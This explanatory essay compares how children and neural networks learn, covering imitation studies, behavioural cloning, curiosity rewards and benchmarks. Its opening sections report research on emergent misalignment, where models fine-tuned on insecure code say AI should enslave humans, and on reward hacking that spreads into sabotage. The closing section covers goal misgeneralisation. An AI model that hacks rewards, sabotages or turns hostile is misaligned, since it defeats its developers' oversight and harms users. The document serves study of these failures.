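Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that a stated reason can make a large difference to what a language model learns. They fine-tuned OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the response contained a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while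 the original model never did. They call such broad bad behaviour after training on a narrow task "emergent misalignment".

In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The broad misbehaviour almost disappeared. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, notes that the original effects were strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. It also notes that training on secure code did not produce these effects.

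The flawed code alone therefore cannot explain the broad change. A malicious or careless programmer would give such code when asked simply for a program, but a helpful programmer would also give it if the user wanted a flawed program to show a class. In the second case, a person would learn little about the programmer's character from the code, just as a learner could infer little about the word's meaning from a Dalmatian picked without regard to the word.

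### Asking for the behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting turns this finding into a training method. Engineers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on responses that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The method also reduced emergent misalignment after training on insecure code.

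Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, applied the technique to programs that pass the tests supplied with a task but fail on other inputs. The requests in their training data explicitly asked for such programs. Across four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour without losing much of the ability the researchers wanted to teach.

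Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested a similar instruction in reinforcement learning in 2025. Their models had learned reward hacking, or obtaining the reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program's tests pass artificially. The models then also behaved badly in other ways, including sabotage. A one-line change to the instructions, which presented reward hacking as acceptable during training, reduced this wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the models still hacked the reward in more than 99% of cases.

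Engineers also have to know which behaviour to ask for, but they may not notice an unwanted pattern in a large set of examples. An inoculated model has still trained on the behaviour, so a later request that resembles the training instruction may lead the model to produce it again.

### Intentions or conditioning on text

The added text may work by making the response less surprising, which is a simpler explanation than reasoning about intentions. Suppose a model gives the first token of a security flaw a probability of 0.1 after a plain request and 0.8 after a request that mentions a class. The error for that token is 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so training with the stated reason pushes the weights much less towards writing flaws in general. Tan and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. It also fits Wichers and colleagues' finding that instructions worked better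 as inoculation if they produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training.

To make insecure code more probable after a request from a security teacher, a model must have learned something about human purposes, such as what teachers ask for and why. But the experiments show only that the model uses the stated reason to predict the response, not that it infers why its trainers chose the example.

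The inoculation experiments give some grounds for doubting that neural networks learn from the reason an example was given. The researchers added an instruction to the examples to influence training, but nobody had originally written the Spanish responses because of it. A person who discovered this would probably stop treating the instruction as the reason for the responses, but training has the same effect on the weights whether the stated reason is true or false.

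The children with the squeaking toy were given no such statement. Those in the interrupted group had to infer from the adult's sudden departure that there was more to find. A comparable test for a language model would leave the reason out of the request and supply only evidence about it, such as signs that the person who chose the examples did not know the answer or had to stop halfway. If models fine-tuned on identical responses then generalised differently depending on this evidence, the resemblance to human inference would be much closer.

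## Imitation in people and in machines

A parent opens a stiff jar by tapping the lid on the table and then twisting it. A child who watches can copy both movements, or copy only the result by getting the lid off some other way. If the parent's hand slips and the jar stays shut, the child may still work out what the parent was trying to do and open it. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, call copying the form of an action "imitation" and reproducing its results by one's own means "emulation". In everyday speech, people use "imitation" for both, and for inferring a goal as well, which explains some of the disagreement about whether people learn by imitation.

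### Finishing what an adult could not do

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested 40 children aged 18 months with five objects they could not have seen before, such as a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard. One group of ten first saw an adult complete the intended act with each object three times. Another group saw the adult try and fail three times, for example because a hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell. The adult gave no sign of failure in words or expression. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

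| What the children saw | Trials on which they performed the intended act |
|---|---|
| The complete act | 76% |
| Failed attempts only | 80% |
| The adult handling the object without trying the act | 20% |
| No demonstration | 24% |

The children who had seen only failures did not discover the act by trial and error. They took 5.1 seconds on average to perform it, which was not reliably longer than the 4.0 seconds taken by those who had seen it done. Children in the study could also copy movements, since nine of the ten who saw the adult handle the objects aimlessly reproduced at least one of those actions.

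In a second experiment with 60 children, either a person or a machine with pincers tried to pull the dumbbell apart and slipped. The children watched both closely, but 60% pulled the dumbbell apart after the person's attempt and only 10% after the machine's, so the path of the movement was not enough to suggest the act. Meltzoff left open whether children of this age think of an intention as a mental state that causes behaviour. Familiarity with hands could explain part of the difference, because the children had seen hands pull many things apart and had probably never seen pincers do so.

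In *Conditional Neural Processes for Self-Supervised Goal Discovery in Action Imitation*, Fedozzi, Nagai and colleagues (2026) gave networks a much smaller version of this problem. The networks learned to predict the camera images and joint angles of a simulated robot arm that either grasped an object or moved it. The researchers then tested whether a simple classifier could tell from a network's internal numbers which action was under way. When the networks had observed only the beginning of the action, the classifier succeeded with just one of the four network designs. That design used attention, a mechanism that gives some observations more weight than others. But there were only two possible actions, and the training data showed both completed, whereas the children had to supply an ending they had never seen.

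### The lamp and the blanket

Children might also judge whether an adult's odd method is worth copying. In an earlier experiment, Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by pressing it with the forehead. A week later, two-thirds of them did the same. In 2002 György Gergely, one of the psychologists behind the theory of natural pedagogy, repeated this with Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király and added a condition in which the adult pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. 69% of the infants used their heads when the adult's hands had been free, but only 21% did when her hands had been occupied. All the infants also pressed the lamp with their hands.

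Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants had reasoned about the adult's choice. An adult who uses her head when her hands are free must have a reason. An adult holding a blanket has no alternative, so an infant with free hands does not need to copy that adult.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), however, suspected in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* that a woman wrapped in a blanket looked strange enough to distract infants from her head. They tested 58 infants and added two conditions to the original ones.

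| What the infants saw | Infants who used their heads |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Hands holding the blanket | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Hands holding the blanket, after five minutes of play with the adult wrapped in it | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Hands free, with two red smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 (53%) |

The third row is difficult to reconcile with Gergely's account, because these infants had more time than any others to notice that the adult could not use her hands. The fourth row is weaker evidence, since its result did not differ reliably from either of the first two. Beisert and colleagues say that their findings rule out the rational explanation, but groups of 15 are too small to support that claim. The wrapped adult had also spent the five minutes kicking a ball to the infant, which could have made the head movement look like part of a game played without hands.

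Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2011. Infants have to put their hands on the table to lean forward safely, so they may copy more readily when the adult's hands are on the table too. In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) replied that other explanations fit those results as well.

The effect does not always appear. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 children and found that 46% used their heads whether or not the adult's hands were covered. The adult in their study did not shiver or say she was cold, so the children may have lacked the clue that explained the blanket. The experiments show that one-year-olds remember and copy a strange action, but it remains doubtful that they reason about why the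 adult chose it.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children sometimes copy steps even when they can see that the steps are useless. Horner and Whiten showed 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda, and later 16 children aged three and four in Scotland, how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first pushed a stick into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, then used the stick in a hole at the front to pull out the reward. The box was either opaque or transparent, and the barrier was visible only in the transparent one. Horner and Whiten measured the share of stick insertions that went into the top hole.

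| Group (median) | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when they could not see what it did, and mostly dropped it when they could. Those that started with the transparent box seem to have applied what they learned to the opaque one. The children copied the useless step in every condition, even though the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and then left the room.

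Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named this behaviour overimitation and tried hard to stop it. They trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless actions. For example, an adult would tap the side of a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and the children earned praise for saying that the feather was "silly". The adult then opened new, largely transparent puzzle objects, again with a useless step. Depending on the object, the trained children's odds of operating the useless mechanism were 5 to 147 times those of 62 other children who had to open the objects without a demonstration. Children who had done best in the training copied the useless step just as much as the rest.

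The experimenter then told the children that the study was over and, because he was in a hurry, asked them to check quickly whether the toys were back inside the objects. Copying fell reliably for only one of the three objects, and even then it was four times as common as among children who had seen no demonstration. Finally, the researchers warned 29 new children that the adult might do something silly and told them to do only what was necessary, but they copied as much as the earlier children had.

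### A mistaken cause or a social rule

Lyons and colleagues propose that these results come from what children believe about the object. A child who sees an adult deliberately operate an unfamiliar device automatically takes each step to be a cause of the outcome. This is usually a good policy because many devices have hidden workings, and it misleads the child only when an adult does something pointless on purpose. The details of the copying fit this account fairly well. Of the children who copied the useless turning of a metal basket after seeing an adult use an awkward handle, 78% turned it in an easier way, reproducing what the adult did to the basket but not the exact method.

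Children may also copy for social reasons, either to share an activity with the adult or because they think the adult expects it. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a normative explanation, in which the child thinks everyone ought to do the task this way and that leaving out a step would be a mistake. Many human practices do work like this, such as blowing out the candles at a birthday party, which people expect even though it has no causal use.

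The causal account predicts that children copy less once they understand the task. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* tested this with familiar objects and found that 62% of the children still copied at least one useless act. Older children copied more, and children who copied an act rated it as less rational than did children who had not copied it. According to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschool children do. This increase with age is hard to explain by a false belief about causes, because the belief would have to grow stronger as people get older.

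But simple social pressure does not explain everything either. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports frequent copying by children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment and had no social interaction with the person they copied. Mistaken causal beliefs probably matter most for young children and unfamiliar devices, and social rules for older people and familiar objects. Chimpanzees are less influenced by both, which makes them more efficient with a transparent box. However, a learner that drops every step whose purpose it cannot see will also drop some that matter.

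### Training a network to copy

Behavioural cloning means training a network to output the action a demonstrator took in each situation. The training data are pairs of a situation s, such as a camera image of a road, and an action a, such as a turn of the steering wheel. The usual loss is

loss = −[ln p(a₁ | s₁) + ln p(a₂ | s₂) + … + ln p(aₙ | sₙ)],

where p(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to the demonstrator's action in that situation. This is the tapir network's loss with actions in place of animal names. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is the same procedure, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action.

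The loss falls only when the network matches what the demonstrator did. A robot trained this way on Meltzoff's failed demonstrations would learn to let its gripper slip off the dumbbell. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a goal that would explain the demonstrator's actions, then trains the robot to pursue it. This is closer to what the 18-month-olds seem to have done, but many goals fit the same actions, and the method will treat slipping as the goal unless it allows for clumsiness.

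### How small errors add up

When a classifier mistakes a tapir for a pig, the error doesn't affect which photograph it sees next. But when a network trained to drive by copying a person steers slightly too far left, the error changes the next image it receives. That image may show the car closer to the kerb than the person ever drove, so the training data may have no example of what to do there.

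Suppose the network differs from the demonstrator in a fraction e of the demonstrator's situations, the task takes T steps, and each wrong step costs 1. Over the whole task, the expected number of first mistakes is at most e × T. After a first mistake the network may be in unfamiliar territory, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which costs at most T. The expected cost is therefore at most

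(e × T) × T = eT².

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved this bound in 2010. With e = 0.01 and T = 100, it equals 100, which means failing at every step. A network with an average error rate of 1% can do this badly if it always gets the first step wrong, even though it would have got the other 99 right after a correct first step.

In 2011 Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, described a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The network performs the task itself, and the demonstrator says what the right action would have been in each situation it reached. Engineers add these answers to the training data, train the network again and repeat the process. The error rate e now refers to situations the network itself reaches. If the network recovers from each mistake within about one step, the total is about e × T, or 1 in this example.

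| Steps in the task (e = 0.01) | Worst case without recovery (eT²) | Same risk at every step, no recovery | Corrected in its own situations, mistakes recoverable (eT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 37.2 | 1 |

The last column depends on the learner being able to recover from mistakes. If the road runs along a cliff, the demonstrator's advice can't help a driver who has already gone over the edge. Where recovery is possible, the difference can be large. In a kart-racing game, extra laps by the demonstrator barely helped a driver trained by cloning, because all the laps were alike, while one trained with DAgger eventually stopped falling off the track. Parents teaching a child to tie shoelaces naturally give this kind of correction, since they are responding to a tangle the child made.

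### Braking because the brake light is on

A cloned network can also learn to base an action on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many video frames, so the light in the recordings predicts very well whether the driver is braking. A network can reach a low loss by learning to brake when the light is on. When the network drives by itself and a pedestrian appears, the light is off, so the network does not brake. It drives better if the engineers cover the dashboard, even though it then has less information.

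De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in video games by displaying the player's previous action on the screen, which made cloned players worse. To solve it, they trained a network that could act on many subsets of its inputs, then found the right subset by asking the demonstrator about a few situations or by playing the game and checking the score. More recordings of the same kind would not have helped, because the misleading cue is equally reliable in all of them.

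This is a shortcut like the forest behind the tapir, but here the network's own behaviour breaks the pattern it relies on. Over-imitation is also a confusion about causes, at least on Lyons's account, but the child loses only a few seconds and still gets the toy out. The network fails at its task because it has learned to use an effect of braking as a signal to brake.

Current training reduces both problems mainly by letting the network act. Some robots output a short sequence of movements at a time, which leaves fewer points where an error can start but makes the robot slower to react to surprises. The robotics company Physical Intelligence described a fuller approach in November 2025. Its model π*0.6 learns from demonstrations, then from people who take over when the robot goes wrong, and then from practice with rewards. Developers of language models do something similar. In the distillation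 stage of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a teacher model supplies targets for text that the learning model itself produced. This is the central idea of DAgger, with a network as the demonstrator. Reinforcement learning also exposes a model to the results of its own earlier steps. However, a false cue will survive all of this training if it never fails during practice.

### Whether people learn by imitation

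In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that children begin by imitating, and Sutton flatly disagreed. In his view, infants wave their hands, move their eyes and see what happens. They may want to make a sound they have heard, but nobody gives them a target for the muscle movements that produce it. He argued that psychologists recognise prediction and trial-and-error learning as basic processes, but not imitation, and that schooling is too unusual to base a theory on.

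Patel replied by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on cultural learning. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes a long series of steps, from making bait to preparing the meat safely, and no individual could work them all out by reasoning. Each generation has to copy its elders, perhaps with small changes, and so knowledge accumulates. Sutton accepted this account but called such copying a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals.

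The experiments with children support parts of both positions. Children clearly learn from watching others by 14 months, and possibly much earlier. *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?* combined 336 results from 33 samples of newborns and found a moderate average effect (d = 0.68), but the results varied greatly between studies, and none of the 13 features of method examined explained why. The evidence is stronger for Sutton's narrower point about muscles. In *Human Toddlers' Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors Provide No Evidence*, adults hit a cup with a bent elbow. None of the youngest children used an elbow, and about two-thirds hit the cup with an open hand. By age two, 41% used the elbow, and by two and a half, 72% did. Some children looked back and forth between the adult's arm and their own while trying to match the posture. Watching gave them a goal, but they had to find the movement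 themselves, whereas a robot trained on recordings made by remote control receives the movement directly.

In a written reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous. He described next-token prediction as reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts for one token. The mathematics supports him up to a point. Suppose a model picks a token at random according to its own probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the real text and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is p, the probability it gives to the correct token, and

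gradient of p = p × gradient of ln p.

Imitation training follows the gradient of ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the correct token follows the gradient of p, which is p times the gradient of ln p, so for a single example both methods push the weights in the same direction. But if p is 0.001, the push from reinforcement learning is on average a thousand times weaker, because the model has to produce the correct token before it receives any reward. Over many examples, imitation makes the model's probabilities match how often people choose each word, while this reward makes the model choose the most common word every time.

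This also explains why developers usually train models to imitate first. Patel argues that a model that has never seen a proof would almost never produce a correct one by chance, so it would have nothing to learn from. He also compares two programs that play the board game Go. AlphaGo started from human games and AlphaZero did not. Both became better than any person, but AlphaZero was stronger. Human examples were therefore unnecessary for Go, where a program can play itself millions of times and the rules determine who won. Patel concedes that no method of machine learning fully describes how people learn. He and Sutton still disagree, mostly about whether imitation is a good place to start, and the success of models trained in this order supports Patel's view.

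### Passing on knowledge and adding to it

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks imitation is powerful but limited. With Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, she argued in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023) that large language models, like writing or libraries, are a cultural technology that passes on what people have already discovered, whereas children also make discoveries of their own. She returned to this contrast in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (July 2026).

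Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik tested the idea with tools. One problem was to draw a circle without a pair of compasses, using a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove. Most people associate the ruler with compasses, but only the teapot would work. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 96%. The best model, GPT-4, did so 76% of the time, and the other four ranged from 9% to 59%. When asked only which objects go together, GPT-4 scored 83%, close to the children's 88%.

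The results fit Gopnik's argument, but they are only modest evidence of a general limit. GPT-4 scored only nine points below the children, the models are now more than three years old, and choosing a teapot from a list of three is a small innovation.

Mathematics is a harder test, because a proof of an open problem cannot be copied from anyone. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces, that December. AI models can therefore do more than transmit what people already know.

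A narrower version of Gopnik's argument may still be right. The argument was about learning by imitation, and developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Mathematics suits this unusually well because software can verify a proof without a physical test, whereas the child with the teapot has to put it on the paper and draw round it to find out whether the idea works.

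## Curiosity, reward and the choice of what to learn

A child who tries out the teapot has also chosen what to find out next. Babies make such choices before they can crawl. They look at one thing rather than another and turn away when they have seen enough, and so select part of their own training data. Intrinsic motivation is a drive to explore or learn that does not depend on an outside reward. Researchers have tried to measure it in infants and to build it into machines.

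### When infants look away

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) measured which events hold an infant's attention. They showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of animated boxes that opened and closed repeatedly. Each box contained a toy the first time it opened. After that, the toy appeared with a probability that was fixed for each box and ranged from 0 to 1 across the series. Each animation ran until the infant looked away for a full second.

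The researchers then calculated how surprising each event would have been to an ideal learner that had watched the same box. The measure is

surprisal = −log₂ p(event),

where p is the probability the learner gave to the event beforehand, and the unit is the bit. This learner starts out treating a toy and an empty box as equally likely, then adjusts by counting. If the toy has appeared ten times out of ten, the learner expects it again with a probability of 11/12. Another appearance then has a surprisal of 0.13 bits, and an empty box 3.58 bits. After six appearances and four empty boxes, one more empty box has a surprisal of 1.26 bits.

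The infants were least likely to look away when an event's surprisal was about 1.25 bits, and more likely to do so when it was very predictable or very surprising. This U-shaped pattern was slight, with each standardised unit of squared surprisal raising the chance of looking away by only 5% (p = 0.049). In a second experiment, 30 infants watched three boxes at once, and the increase was 31% or 43%, depending on whether the ideal learner accounted for the order of events. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites similar preferences for medium complexity in older children and adults. Kidd and colleagues did not test whether infants learned more from the events they kept watching.

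Surprisal is the same quantity as the tapir network's loss, apart from the base of the logarithm, but the network does not control which photographs it is shown. The training program keeps presenting photographs that the network already classifies with near certainty. It adjusts the weights most for the photographs with the highest loss, including a pig mislabelled "tapir". Engineers can avoid some of this waste with active learning, in which a person labels the photographs that the network classifies with the least certainty. Even then, the selection is limited to photographs that someone has already taken, while the child at the zoo can walk round to see the tapir from behind.

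### Objects that behave impossibly

Infants do not always turn away from very surprising events. In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) tested 110 infants aged 11 months with events that seemed to break the laws of physics. In one, a ball rolled down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a solid wall. When the experimenter removed the screen, the ball was either resting against the wall or, impossibly, on the far side of it. Other infants saw an object go behind one screen and turn up behind another.

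All the infants had ten seconds to look at the outcome. The experimenter then moved the object up and down for 12 seconds while a sound, such as a squeak, played. In the test, this object and a new one moved together while the same sound played. Infants who had learned which object made the sound should have looked more at that object. Among the 40 infants in this experiment, only those who had seen an impossible event did so reliably.

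Two other groups of infants helped rule out simpler explanations. One group heard an unfamiliar sound during the test and did not look more at the impossible object, so infants were not just staring at whatever had surprised them. The other group did not learn the sound of a different object that the experimenter brought in after an impossible event, though they might have if surprise made them more alert in general.

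In the last experiment, 40 infants had a minute to play with the object from the event and a new toy. Infants who had seen the object do something impossible preferred it to the new toy. They tended to bang an object that had passed through a wall and to drop one that had floated. The overall difference in how they handled the objects was statistically clear (p = 0.004), but each group had only ten infants, and the separate results for banging (p = 0.029) and dropping (p = 0.056) were much weaker.

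An infant who sees a ball seem to pass through a wall, and then bangs it on the table, may be testing whether the ball is solid or only trying to repeat the event. Perez and Feigenson (2021) investigated this difference in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*. They first confirmed with 46 infants that an impossible event increases exploration. They then showed other infants the same event, but afterwards explained it by revealing a large hole in the wall. These infants explored the object no more than usual. The result held in a further group, in which infants who looked longer at the hole explored the object less. If the event had simply excited the infants, the hole should have made little difference.

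*Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* notes that psychologists still disagree about whether the visual appearance of such events is the only reason infants look longer at them. Appearance is a less convincing explanation for the hole experiment, because all the infants whose exploration changed had seen the same impossible outcome. The experiments also fit the Goldilocks pattern better than they seem to, because although a ball passing through a wall is very surprising, an infant who can pick up the ball has some chance of finding out why it happened.

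### Playing without a score

Older children can explore for much longer, in settings with far more to discover. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 children aged 8 to 12, 24 adults and several kinds of AI agent in Crafter, a simple game resembling Minecraft. Players can collect wood, make a pickaxe, mine coal and fight monsters, but nobody told them this, and the game had no stated goal or visible score. In up to 20 minutes of play, the children took more than 1,300 actions on average, and the adults more than 2,700.

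The researchers trained the agents from scratch by reinforcement learning, for a million steps each. One type received a reward for moving from familiar situations into unfamiliar ones, and another for reaching as wide a variety of situations as possible. The adults explored further than both types on every measure. The children did about as well as the agents that sought unfamiliar situations, but visited more of the map.

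People got much further with a few thousand actions than these agents did with a million. The comparison does not isolate the effect of curiosity, because people had the advantage of knowing what trees and axes are for. Many had also played Minecraft, including 77% of the children, although this made little difference to their results.

Lidayan and colleagues also measured empowerment, or how far a player's choice of action determines what happens next. A player with wood beside a crafting table has high empowerment, because different actions reliably lead to different results. Both children and adults who gained more empowerment and saw a wider variety of situations achieved more. Trying many new actions was linked to success only in adults, perhaps because more of the children's experiments had no effect. Ten children talked to themselves enough for further analysis, and those who more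 often stated goals, such as "I need meat!", achieved more (r = 0.80). This is only weak evidence that setting goals helps, because the sample was small and children who were keener to explore may simply have announced more goals.

### Curiosity as a number

Engineers build curiosity into a reinforcement learner by adding an intrinsic reward, which the learner's own program calculates, to any reward from outside. A simple version pays the learner for being wrong about what will happen:

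reward = (what happened − what the learner predicted)².

This sends the learner towards things it does not yet understand. As its predictions improve, the reward shrinks and the learner moves on.

The method fails when something can never become predictable. Suppose a room contains a television showing random noise, with each pixel equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). The best prediction for every pixel is 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25, however long the learner watches. A new toy might start with an error of 0.20 that falls with practice, so a learner that seeks the largest error will never leave the television. Children could in principle get stuck in the same way, and *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* gives the pattern of raindrops as an everyday equivalent.

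A learner can avoid the trap by seeking learning progress, the rate at which its errors fall:

reward = average error a while ago − average error now.

| What the learner attends to | Error at first | Error after 10 minutes | Error after 20 minutes | Progress in first 10 minutes | Progress in next 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New toy | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
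| Television showing noise | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Under this rule, the learner gets a reward only from the toy. The rule also predicts something like the Goldilocks effect, since the learner would stop attending to both the wall and the television. But Kidd and colleagues measured surprisal rather than progress, so their results fit this explanation but don't test it.

Learning progress is difficult to use as a reward. The learner has to keep a record of its errors for each activity, and it can mistake a run of lucky guesses about what the television will show for improvement. The rule also rewards memorising a telephone directory as much as learning to walk, if the errors fall at the same rate.

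Rewarding novelty instead of prediction error does not by itself solve the noisy-television problem. Lidayan and colleagues credited a player with ln(1 + N) units of information for trying an action N times in a given situation, so the first attempt adds 0.69 and the tenth only 0.10. But every picture on a noisy television is new, so a learner that treats each picture as a separate situation is always on its first attempt. The researchers suspect that their agents had a mild form of this problem, pursuing trivial differences between scenes in which people saw the same few trees.

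### Curious robots that follow commands

*Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2026), a study from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, tested whether curiosity helps a machine learn what commands mean. Its simulated robot had two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. It received commands such as "push left red pillar", made from six verbs, six colours and five objects. Of the 180 possible commands, the robot practised 60, and the other 120 were used to test whether it could generalise.

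The reward for each movement had three parts:

reward = KL(estimate after ‖ estimate before) + reward for obeying the command + randomness of movement.

The first part, curiosity, measures how much the robot's internal estimate of its situation changes once it sees, feels or hears the result of a movement. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the work on head-camera video. While the robot seeks out these changes, a separate part of its network makes them smaller by learning to predict what will happen.

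After 60,000 rounds of training, ten robots given a curiosity reward carried out an average of 85.1% of the commands they had not practised. Robots without the reward carried out 41% at that point and needed 120,000 rounds to reach 80.8%. The reward thus roughly halved the learning time, but the robots could also learn without it.

OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* describes behaviour resembling play midway through training, when the robots knocked objects over although no command required it. A second voice named any goal a robot achieved, whether or not it had been told to, which made this play more useful than it would have been to a robot on its own. A robot that accidentally pushed the red pillar left would hear the matching words, much as a toddler hears the name of a toy it has just picked up. Robots whose curiosity extended to this voice learned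 best. The experiment therefore supports the value of curiosity combined with a very attentive tutor.

The number of possible commands also mattered. With only 48, the curious robots' success rate on unpractised commands was about 25%, according to OIST. Tinker and colleagues also caution that their robots began without the months of social and physical experience that infants have before they understand much language. The robots still learned slowly by a child's standards, making tens of thousands of attempts at a few simple actions.

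### Watching, acting and switching between them

Curiosity determines what a learner explores, but a child must also decide when to stop exploring and watch someone else. In a March 2026 proposal, Dupoux and colleagues divide learning among three parts.

System A learns by observation, finding patterns in sights and sounds and predicting what comes next. It handles large amounts of data well, but it cannot choose what data it needs and has trouble telling causes from coincidences. System B learns by trying things and adjusting to the results. It can find solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it usually needs very many attempts.

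Systems A and B can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can predict the results of an action before System B tries it, and its prediction errors can serve as a curiosity reward. System B can turn the head, pick up a toy or knock over a tower, which gives System A more informative things to observe.

System M, for "meta-control", switches between these ways of learning. It monitors a few summary signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty, tiredness or another person's direct gaze, but does not process sights or sounds itself. Based on these signals, it opens or closes the connections between the other systems and a memory of past events. For example, a toddler whose predictions about a new toy keep failing might experiment with it, then switch to watching when an adult makes eye contact and picks the toy up. At night, System M could shut out new input and replay the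 day's events for the other two systems to learn from.

Engineers have built many of System M's functions separately. MuZero and Dreamer, two game-playing programs, combine a learned model of the game with planning. Other programs replay the experiences they predicted least accurately, or generate practice tasks at the edge of a learner's ability. Curiosity rewards are common in research on video games but still rare in robotics. Nobody has joined all these functions under one controller, and Dupoux and colleagues call System M a blueprint.

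Dupoux and colleagues also propose that System M's switching rules should be fixed in advance, as if by evolution. This is the most doubtful part of the proposal, because people learn some of their learning strategies, for instance at school. They reply that a fixed controller could still support learning through communication, and so let a person acquire new strategies. The parts are also hard to start up together, because System M needs reliable signals of uncertainty from systems that have not yet learned anything.

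### Games without instructions

General-purpose models trained in a fixed order, with no System M, have meanwhile become much better at exploring. The clearest measure is a set of games in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Each game uses a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or click a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has at least six levels, which get harder by combining what the player has already discovered.

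The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so a player who tries everything at random scores very low. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. People can solve all the games, most of them within a few minutes. In March 2026, the leading AI models scored below 1%.

In November, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Part of the rise came from how developers ran the models. OpenAI reported in a July post, cited by *DiG-bench* (2026), that enabling two settings had tripled its scores.

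The games measure how efficiently a model explores once someone has given it something worth exploring, but not what it would choose to investigate if left alone. Kidd and colleagues measured that choice in infants, and System M is meant to make it.

### A coin at the end of the level

Most of what a model learns by reinforcement still depends on rewards that developers set, and a learner can earn those rewards without learning the goal the developers intended. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described agents that had learned to play well on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

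This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward, so the reward favoured neither. The agent's mistake resembles the tapir network's reliance on the forest, except that the agent still acted competently in pursuit of the wrong goal, whereas a network that fails to recognise animals only gives wrong answers.

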